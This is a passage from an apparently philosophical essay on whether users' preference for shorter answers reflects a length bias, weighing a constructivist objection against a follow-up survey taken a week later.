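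A constructivist could object that asking a week later is just another way of asking, like asking Joe about the cake when he is in front of the mirror. But these users have since found out whether they needed the background and examples, while Joe learned nothing new before he reached the mirror. If those with shorter answers remembered as much and were happier with the time they had spent, that would support the correction without assuming that length is a bias. If they remembered less but still preferred the shorter answers, that would suggest that B is the users' informed preference, though A is the better explanation.
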